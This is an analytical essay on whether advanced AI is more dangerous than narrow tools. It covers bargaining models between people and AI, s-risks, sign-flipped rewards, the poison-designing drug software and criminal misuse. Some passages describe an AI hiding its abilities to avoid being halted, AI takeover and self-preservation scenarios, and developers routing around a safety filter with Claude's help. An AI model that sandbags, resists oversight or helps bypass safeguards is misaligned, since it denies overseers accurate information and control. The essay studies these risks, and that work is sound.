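The other problem arises even if both sides know the odds. Suppose people have a 90% chance of winning today, but the AI is improving and will have a 90% chance next year. If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in each of the two years, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, the AI might give them everything this year. But next year it could expect 0.72 from a war, so it would leave them with at most 0.28. That adds up to at most 1.28, so people would do better to attack now.

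Both sides would be better off if the AI could make a binding promise to leave people 0.9 in each year. People would get 1.8 instead of 1.44, and the AI would get 0.2 instead of the 0.16 it could expect from a war it would probably lose. But once the AI was stronger, nobody could make it keep the promise. Goldstein gives historical examples of attacks launched in anticipation of a shift in power, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

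A war with an AI might also be harder to limit than a war between countries. Human enemies often avoid certain targets or weapons because each side can expect the other to do the same. An AI might have no civilians, no cities and no fear of disease, so people would have little to offer in return for its restraint, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities more carefully, slowing their growth, and even giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica.

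Goldstein's model covers only AI systems with roughly human levels of power. Goldstein notes that it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side risks almost nothing. Deterrence is therefore most relevant before an AI becomes the superintelligence in the original argument.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows how this protection could fade. The AI in the model can be completely indifferent to people. It will then agree to leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

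x < (1 − θ) + γ

Here x is the share of resources that people need to be that well off. The AI's independence is θ, so 1 − θ is the share of its output it would lose without people's cooperation. The last term, γ, is the damage people could do if talks failed, as a share of what the AI could produce with all the resources.

Suppose that people need 10% of the resources. An AI that would lose 30% of its output without people can gain by leaving them that 10%. If better robots reduce the loss to 4%, people must also be able to threaten damage worth more than 6% of the AI's output. A threat of 8% would be enough. But if the AI then becomes ten times more productive while people can do only the same amount of damage as before, the threat shrinks to 0.8% of its output, and the AI no longer gains by leaving them the resources. In this model, extra capability doesn't by itself make the AI less dependent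 on people, but it does make their threats smaller relative to its output.

If this condition fails, the AI has no reason to agree to leave people as well off as they were before. If people also lose something when talks fail, they end up worse off, though not necessarily dead, since the loss could be anything from modest to total. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good deal either. An AI in a strong bargaining position would give people only enough to keep them working. Mohseni also shows that if the AI could get the same help from several groups, they would undercut one another until none of them gained anything from being needed. The tens of millions of people in the supply chain would have real power over an AI only if they acted together, or if some of them controlled something that it could not get elsewhere.

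People might want to stop the AI while they still can, but they would have to recognise when to act. Mohseni proves that if people are known to halt any AI that becomes too capable, even a well-meaning AI may have a reason to hide its abilities, provided that hiding them is easy enough and hard enough to detect. This safety rule could therefore leave people without the information they need to apply it.

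*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a simple game between people and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broadly human abilities. People either trust the AGI or shut it down first, and it either cooperates or fights. Suppose people value its help at 10, shutting it down at −5 and a takeover at −100. They should then trust it only if they think the chance that it will fight is below about 14%. But an AGI that expected people to shut it down would have a stronger reason to fight first, which is the same problem Schelling saw in nuclear strategy.

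The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig draws the opposite conclusion from this mutual vulnerability. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reports his argument that people should surrender in advance if the chance that an AGI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold. The paper objects that a game in which each side moves only once is too simple for a relationship that would continue for years. It also warns that people could not enforce any arrangement once the AGI had surpassed them, and surrendering early would give up whatever power they had to enforce one before then.

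Mohseni thinks that while people can still halt the AI, they should use that power to secure binding commitments. It would be hard to find someone to enforce these later. If another AI is the enforcer, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If developers instead build a constraint into the first AI, they have to solve much the same problem as making it care about people.

An AI that no longer needed people would also have less to fear from them, so it might have no reason to attack even those with nothing to bargain with. Mohseni accepts that it could leave people as well off as before if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything they have. But it could still ruin them without attacking, by outbidding them for land and energy.

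## Is indifference worse than hostility?

An indifferent superintelligence might ruin people without attacking them, but a hostile one would try to hurt them. To see how indifference affects the danger, we have to compare motives at the same level of capability, which the original argument doesn't do. The table gives a plausible worst outcome for each combination of capability and motive.

| | Indifferent | Hostile |
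|---|---|---|
| **Human-level capability** | Traders enslave millions of people for profit | A dictator orders genocide and torture |
| **Superhuman capability** | Everyone dies as a side effect | Everyone stays alive and suffers, with no way out |

Hostility is at least as bad as indifference when the two systems are equally capable. Suppose two superintelligences can each bring about the same three outcomes: people flourish, people die out, or people live on in torment. A hostile system whose only goal is to make people's lives worse picks torment, while an indifferent system whose only goal is to make paperclips picks whichever outcome contains the most paperclips. That might also be torment, but it can't be worse, because torment is the worst of the three. The same reasoning works for any number of outcomes.

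Hostile people rarely want to harm everyone. A dictator who hates one minority may want everyone else alive to pay taxes and praise him, and those people would be better off under him than under a superintelligence that gave their welfare no weight.

The comparison is also between single agents, but indifferent people greatly outnumber cruel ones. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, note that ships carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery across the Atlantic, and that people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012. The traders and farmers mostly wanted money. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* similarly describes how European states in the Scramble for Africa drew borders with little regard for the people living there and took their labour and resources. Indifference may therefore have done more harm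 in total than hatred, even if a cruel person does more than a careless one with the same power.

Harm from indifference at least ends when it stops being useful. If growing meat from cells became cheaper than factory farming, the farms could close without anyone becoming kinder. A sadist wouldn't switch to the cheaper method, because the sadist wants the suffering.

### Fates worse than extinction

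Researchers call the worst outcomes suffering risks, or s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts them by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of a large project, agential ones are harms that someone intends, and natural ones happen without anyone acting.

Many people think that some lives are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom said that being unable to get out of bed or needing a feeding tube to live would be worse than death. The patients were mostly judging conditions they hadn't experienced, so their answers are weak evidence of how bad those conditions are. But it is much harder to deny that years of torture with no hope of rescue would be worse than death.

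How much worse a hostile superintelligence would be than an indifferent one depends on one's ethics. On a simple scale that Sotala and Gloor describe, a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1, and never existing as 0. If N people would otherwise have led happy lives, an indifferent system that caused extinction would lose N, and a hostile one that made them all miserable would lose 2N, which is only twice as bad. But some people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Someone who counted a life of torment as −10,000 would think the hostile system about 10,000 times as bad.

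### Suffering without hatred

A strictly indifferent system might also do worse than kill people. Sotala and Gloor suggest that it could build worker programs that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them. It could also simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study how they react, and delete them. By one published estimate, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion suffered, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, roughly 85,000 times the number of people who have ever lived. All this assumes that programs can suffer, and nobody knows whether they can.

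Living people could suffer as well. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) lists, among the dangers of misaligned AI, a system that inflicts suffering to make people comply. Slave owners did this for the same reason. A system in conflict with a rival that cared about suffering could also create suffering minds as hostages. It could do any of this without hatred if it had reason to expect the threat to work. If the rival refused to give in, the system might carry out the threat so that others would believe the next one.

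### Goals that nearly match human values

Trying to make an AI care about people can raise the risk of a terrible outcome. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines an AI that contains V, a complete and correct description of what people value. If one sign were flipped, an AI designed to maximise V would maximise −V instead and create the worst world people could imagine. An extortionist could also use V to work out the most effective threat.

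Something like this has happened on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of a language model's reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while learning to do the opposite of what its developers wanted. They described the result as "maximally bad output". They could fix the code and retrain the model, which might not be possible with a superintelligence.

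Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the AI's goal, so that it treats some harmless object, such as a piece of paper with a particular code on it, as the worst thing in the universe. If the goal were reversed, the AI would fill the universe with paper instead of misery. But an AI working properly might notice that the paper is only a decoy and leave it out of its successors' goals. Yudkowsky therefore prefers never to give an early AI a full description of human values, especially of what people fear more than death. This would be hard with a language model, because it learns what people fear from their writing.

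Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested how easily a reward model's preference for good advice can be reversed. Reward models score the answers of other models during training. They trained one on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers, labelling the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. The original model never preferred the harmful answer in the test pairs, but the retrained versions preferred it in 86% to 97% of pairs from seven other fields, such as law and careers. Training on politeness instead had nothing like this effect.

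The reversal was far from complete. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the retrained versions preferred harmful answers in only 17% or 37% of pairs. Puri and Prakash reversed the labels on purpose, so their result doesn't show how often developers would do it by accident.

A smaller mistake could also cause suffering. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering describes a hypothetical "near miss," in which an AI tries to fill the universe with happy minds but gets "happy" slightly wrong and creates minds with depression or anxiety. The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to give the AI human values, rises as developers get closer to succeeding, and falls to zero if they succeed completely.

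The same essay gives a rough calculation for people who mainly want to reduce suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI built to minimise suffering could remove at most that millionth, while a sign error would create the full amount. Building it would do more harm than good if the chance of a sign error were above one in a million. The millionth is a made-up figure, and the essay doesn't conclude that near misses are worse overall. An AI that almost shared human values might avoid the worst agonies, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid simulating them.

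### Cruel people with a superintelligence

A superintelligence could also be dangerous because it obeyed a cruel person. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) is about people who are highly manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic. Such people often gain power, partly because they want it so much. Hitler had the men who tried to assassinate him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and reportedly watched the film of their deaths many times.

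Past dictators eventually died or lost power. Althaus and Baumann imagine a dictator who has an obedient superintelligence and can upload a mind to a computer. Such a dictator might rule forever, with nobody able to intervene. Solving the technical problem of making an AI do what its owner wants would make this easier.

They are less confident about how much a leader's personality has mattered so far. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as great-power war, "fairly weak". Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm.

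Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares a person who seizes the world with an AI that does so. People are more likely to act from sadism or revenge, which evolution sometimes favoured, while developers try to train AI systems to be kind. But if an AI took over, its training would have at least partly failed, and its values could be much stranger than any person's. A dictator with unlimited wealth would also have fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone. The essay leans towards the view that the AI would be less bad. When it was posted on LessWrong, one commenter recalled that several people there had considered the question and concluded the opposite. There isn't much evidence for either view, because nobody has ever taken over the world.

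### Why indifference could still be the larger worry

A less terrible outcome can deserve more attention than a worse one if it is much more likely. Yudkowsky argues that pursuing most simple goals would rearrange the universe in a way that "merely kills us", and that a fate worse than death is "a much smaller target". Torres also thinks a superintelligence is more likely to destroy people because they are in its way than out of malevolence.

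We can make the counting argument precise by treating goals as random strings of bits. A goal about people has to include a description of them. If that takes 100 bits, a random string has about a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of containing it at a given position, so nearly all goals leave people out. By the same count, kind goals are as rare as malicious ones, because "make people happy" is about as long as "make people miserable". But developers are trying to produce kind goals. A language model also has a concept of people already, so a goal that refers to them takes few extra bits.

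A better reason to expect indifference is that companies can profit from it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the case that a goal such as maximising a company's revenue could be useful for a while and disastrous later. Hardly any customers would pay for an AI that wanted people to suffer. This suggests that indifference is more likely than hostility, but by far less than 2¹⁰⁰ to one. By Greenblatt's estimates, extinction from industrial expansion is less than four times as likely as extinction from an AI's wish to kill people.

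Whether that makes indifference the larger worry depends on how bad torment is. If a hostile superintelligence would be twice as bad as an indifferent one, indifference is the larger worry only if it is more than twice as likely. If a hostile one would be 10,000 times as bad, indifference would have to be more than 10,000 times as likely.

People might be able to bargain with an indifferent system if they had something it wanted, although surrendering or apologising would achieve nothing. This weakens another argument for thinking indifference worse than hostility, which is that nobody can appease an indifferent system. An agent that wanted human suffering as an end in itself would be much harder to deal with. Its interests would be completely opposed to people's, as in Schelling's war of extermination, so no bargain could suit both sides. The enemies whom people have managed to appease usually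 wanted something other than suffering, such as territory.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert (2006) argued in *If only gay sex caused global warming* that people react strongly to villains and weakly to dangers that have none, which suggests that they might overlook an indifferent system. The blog post *If only gay sex caused global warming…* quotes his example of people worrying more about anthrax, which an enemy might send but which kills almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which kills at least a quarter of a million people.

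Gilbert was writing an opinion piece about the climate, and there are counterexamples to his point. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although nobody had released them out of malice. A superintelligence that hated people would also have good reason to hide its hatred until it was too strong to stop, so people might not recognise a hostile AI as a threat either. At most, Gilbert's point shows that people may prepare too little for an indifferent AI.

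### Is "because" the right word?

If an indifferent superintelligence is more dangerous than hostile people with narrow AI tools, the reason is its capability, not its indifference. Making it hate people would not make it safer, and could make it much more dangerous. Reducing its abilities to a human level would remove most of the danger, even if it remained just as indifferent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the severity of a catastrophe depends on factors such as capability, autonomy, access to outside systems and institutional safeguards.

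An indifferent superintelligence would be more dangerous than hostile people with narrow AI tools because it would be more capable, not because it is indifferent. A hostile superintelligence could be worse still. Indifference adds to the danger only in comparison with a superintelligence that would try to avoid harming people.

In the same way, a superintelligence's indifference can explain why it would kill people when one that cared about them wouldn't, but not why it would be more dangerous than human enemies. If it is indifferent, we can't count on it to hold back for people's sake. Something else would have to restrain it, such as its dependence on people or limits on what it could reach.

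## Are advanced systems strictly more dangerous than narrow tools?

The argument's conclusion is that advanced AI is "strictly" more dangerous than narrow AI tools. This could mean that it is more dangerous in every scenario, or only that it is at least as dangerous in every scenario and more dangerous in some. Even the second claim is much stronger than saying that advanced AI is more dangerous on average, as this example with invented numbers shows.

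| Scenario | Chance | Deaths with narrow tools | Deaths with an advanced system |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker wants help with a weapon | 10% | 1 million | 100,000, because the system often refuses |
| The system pursues a goal of its own | 1% | 0 | 8 billion |
| Neither happens | 89% | 0 | 0 |

The advanced system in this example isn't strictly more dangerous than the narrow tools, because it causes fewer deaths in the first scenario. But it is about 800 times as dangerous on average, causing about 80 million deaths compared with 100,000 from the narrow tools. If the chance of the second scenario were below about one in 89,000 instead of 1%, the narrow tools would be more dangerous on average.

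### Can an advanced system do everything a tool can?

The best argument that advanced systems are strictly more dangerous extends a short proof about performance by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent, meaning an AI that acts on its own, can match any tool by only answering questions, and can do better wherever acting helps. The same reasoning seems to apply to danger, because a hostile person could use an advanced system for anything a narrow tool does, and the system might also act on goals of its own.

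A specialised tool may be better at its one task, but an advanced system can operate the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that general-purpose agents can already run specialised biological and chemical software, making that software easier for people with less training to use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, argues that the risks of both misuse and misalignment grow as agents can take a wider range of actions, for example when they can change things as well as look them up.

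The original comparison is also out of date because, by 2026, people who misused AI were mostly using general models rather than narrow tools. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels and found that criminals had mostly adopted the same mainstream products as everyone else. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) calls models that criminals have trained from scratch "vanishingly rare". Most of what criminals sell as their own AI is a mainstream model with its safeguards bypassed, resold access to a mainstream model, or a scam.

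Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* contradicts this, describing criminals systematically developing malicious language models in the first half of 2026. Both companies sell security products, so they have a reason to make the threat sound serious. But even if Flashpoint is right, a malicious language model is a general system, not a tool for one kind of task.

It's less clear how much harm these models have added. Hughes and colleagues found little disruption, and beginners found ready-made scripts more useful than AI coding tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, by contrast describes individuals running hacking campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In most of these operations, Claude carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it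 had stolen. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic picked its most notable cases, whereas Hughes and colleagues looked at ordinary criminals.

### A narrow tool that designed poisons

In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The company's software for proposing new molecules normally rewards useful effects and penalises predicted toxicity. As an experiment, its researchers changed the software to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

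Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the work took only a 2015 Mac, some programming and public data. The software was a narrow tool, so the danger came entirely from what people asked it to do.

Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published the result in 2022. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, points out that nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The experiment therefore shows how easily someone could redirect such a tool, but not how toxic its proposals are. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and skill. Chemicals don't copy themselves as organisms do, so even a terrible new poison would be unlikely to kill everyone.

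The article attracted a lot of official interest. One of its authors, Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, lists contact with the White House, a call from the FBI and invitations from arms-control bodies. A conference report, *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, called such work a "wake-up call". In 2023 Urbina's team published ten recommendations, including limiting access to such software and training scientists to recognise how others might misuse their work. Ekins still asks whether they should have published the original result.

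Safeguards remain rare in AI models for biology. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,100 such models, which found that fewer than 1.5% had any protection against misuse. Many developers also let anyone download their models, and then can't add safeguards to the downloaded copies or see how people use them.

Narrow models are easier to regulate in one respect, because developers usually know what such a model will do before they build it. Hanke and colleagues therefore propose that funders and universities review the riskiest projects before training starts. This would be harder with a general model, which can develop dangerous abilities that nobody planned.

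### Can a system refuse?

The drug-discovery software had no way to refuse when its users asked for poisons. General models sometimes refuse such requests, which is the clearest counterexample to the claim that advanced systems are strictly more dangerous. A narrow tool that always complies is more dangerous in an attacker's hands than a general model that refuses.

An attacker blocked on one model can often try another. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's safety filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developers responded by sending sensitive requests to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists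 intended any harm.

A model's refusal therefore protects people only if no equally capable model will comply. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, ThreatDown counted 6,644 models with labels such as "uncensored" that advertise missing safeguards. People downloaded them about 22 million times in 30 days. These models are weaker than the best commercial ones, and Hughes and colleagues found encouraging evidence that safeguards do limit criminals. Someone who thinks advanced systems are strictly more dangerous could reply that we should compare a narrow tool with an advanced system whose safeguards have been removed. But that comparison would support the claim only for advanced systems without safeguards.

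Making a system refuse the right people is also harder than it sounds. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some influential techniques for preventing misalignment plausibly make misuse easier. A system that perfectly obeys its user will also obey a terrorist. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that an AI with ethical values of its own would reliably refuse to serve vicious ends, while a merely subordinate one would be easier for its overseers to misuse.

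That paper's title implies that an AI with its own ethics creates a different danger. To refuse a murderer, a system has to act on something other than the murderer's instructions. People are safer if it acts on good values, but with distorted values, the same independence could lead it to resist everyone, including the people trying to correct it.

### Harm caused and harm prevented

Advanced AI could also protect people from other dangers, so its net danger is the harm it causes minus the harm it prevents. For example, the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers who exploit them and developers who fix them. ThreatDown reports that Firefox shipped 423 bug fixes in April 2026, up from 31 a year earlier, after its developers used an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI could also help detect diseases and develop vaccines,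 but it leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pandemics, wars and other dangers have a 3% chance of killing most people this century. Suppose also that an advanced system would add a 2% risk of its own but cut the others to 0.5%. The total would fall to about 2.5%, so the system would make people safer overall despite the risk it adds.

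But this compares the advanced system with having no AI at all. If narrow tools could cut the 3% to 1% without adding any danger, people would be better off with the tools. The physicist Aguirre makes a similar case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks scientists and doctors with powerful tools could achieve nearly everything people hope for from more autonomous AI, although some cures would take longer. Net danger therefore depends on how much protection *only* an advanced system could provide. Someone who expects very little such protection will judge advanced AI more dangerous on both measures.

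### Are people the greater threat?

Some researchers worry less about an AI's goals than about the people who use it. In March 2026, Hughes and colleagues wrote that scenarios in which an AI breaks loose and takes over critical systems "seem to be science fiction". They think such talk exaggerates the power of AI, attracts investment, and encourages regulations that only large companies can meet. Anthropic later reported that its models had broken into real systems, which makes part of the scenario harder to dismiss.

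Aguirre takes both dangers seriously. Even if developers could make a superhuman AI do exactly what they wanted, a few companies could end up controlling most of the economy. Violent people would also depend less on accomplices, because a loyal AI would do obviously illegal work that a team of chemists would have to be persuaded to do.

These are good reasons to fear people more than indifferent machines, but not to fear narrow tools more than advanced systems. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would be far more powerful than one with face-recognition software.

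*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could be involved in killing everyone, or almost everyone, by who intended the killing. It illustrates each category with a story.

| Who intends to kill? | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over the economy, solar panels replace farms, and most people starve |
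| States | Drone fleets automatically retaliate against each other until almost everyone is dead |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse an attack in a simulated world, then carry it out |
| An AI | AI systems take over, then use people and other living things as materials |

A scenario that fits several categories goes in the first one that applies. Killing counts as intentional even if the killers meant only some of the victims to die. These rules put every possible scenario in exactly one category, so people would have to prevent all five kinds to be safe. But the classification contains no probabilities, so we can't infer how dangerous people are compared with AI from the fact that three of the five categories involve human intentions.

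The anthill argument fits two categories. Deaths that are purely a side effect belong in the first, while an AI that kills people to remove an obstacle belongs in the last. The first story doesn't include a single superintelligence. In it, many robots pursue ordinary business, and people no longer have enough money or votes to protect their farms.

The last story is a problem for the view that narrow systems are safe. In it, governments and the public restrict AI with broad abilities but let "narrow" AI act freely. One narrow system, which makes entertainment for social media, has learned from human behaviour to try to survive. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another company, who hands over a copy of a general AI. The drones in the second story also do only one kind of work, but they fight without waiting for orders. Neither system is a narrow *tool*, because both act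 on their own. A rule based only on how many tasks a system can do would not distinguish them from tools.

### Building tools instead of superintelligence

Aguirre's proposal distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he sees the worst danger in systems that combine high levels of all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a very capable system that only answers questions is general but passive. Aguirre would allow many systems of these kinds, regulated according to their risks. He doesn't consider them harmless, and compares a tool to a chainsaw and a fully autonomous general AI to a pet tiger.

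To keep companies from building AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous, Aguirre wants governments to cap the computation used for any AI system, initially at a total of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. No trained system had reached that level when he proposed the cap in March 2025. He would also make developers liable for any harm such systems cause, even without proof of negligence. Developers could avoid this strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

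A cap on computing power would not restrict a poison-designing program that runs on a 2015 Mac. Aguirre recognises the general problem and suggests that an expert virology system should face tighter rules even if it is narrow and passive. He also warns that the cap could become obsolete. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same happened with the most capable AI, five years of progress would let developers do about 100 times as much under the same cap.

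The engineer Eric Drexler has suggested organising advanced AI as what he calls comprehensive AI services. Many specialised systems would each perform a limited task, and people would combine their results, so no single agent would need broad, long-term goals. Aguirre likes this approach because people can inspect what passes between the systems. Drexler doesn't dismiss the danger from agents, and writes that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated", in a passage quoted in the forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*.

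Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a powerful system that has no goals in the world. One part of their "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could help scientists, assist research on safer superintelligence, and check what other AI systems are about to do.

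For example, an agent might propose changing the settings of a power grid. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that this causes serious harm. If people had set a limit of one in a million and the estimate was one in 10,000, the system would block the change.

Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events, since a forecast of an election result might change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen in an imaginary world where it didn't exist. They expect more computing power to make it both safer and more accurate, because its training would have a single best solution and more computing would bring the system closer to it. The system was still a research plan, and the plan addresses the danger of an AI's own goals better than the danger of misuse, because a good theory of how diseases spread would be useful to an attacker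 even if the AI had no goals.

The usual objection to all these proposals is that people will turn the tools into agents. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says that software such as Google Maps calculates which route scores best and then shows it to the driver. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky argued that programmers can easily choose the safer option of having the software show its result, but this also means that they can easily change it to act on the result instead.

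People often have good reason to turn tools into agents. If half the time a trading program needs for each decision is spent waiting for a person's approval, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed while that person stays involved. Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from and which experiments to run. *Tools want to become agents* adds that someone who asks a tool for the best plan may get one in which the tool itself does the work, since it may be the most capable thing its owner has. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that training AI systems to solve harder problems makes them behave more like agents anyway, and that companies want this because their customers do.

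The development of language models supports this objection, since companies turned chatbots that answered questions into agents that write software and operate computers for hours. But commercial pressure doesn't always decide what gets built. Aguirre points out that armies have not created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. Companies gain much more from AI agents than armies would from clones, so a policy of building only tools would need strong enforcement. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody could easily make autonomous.
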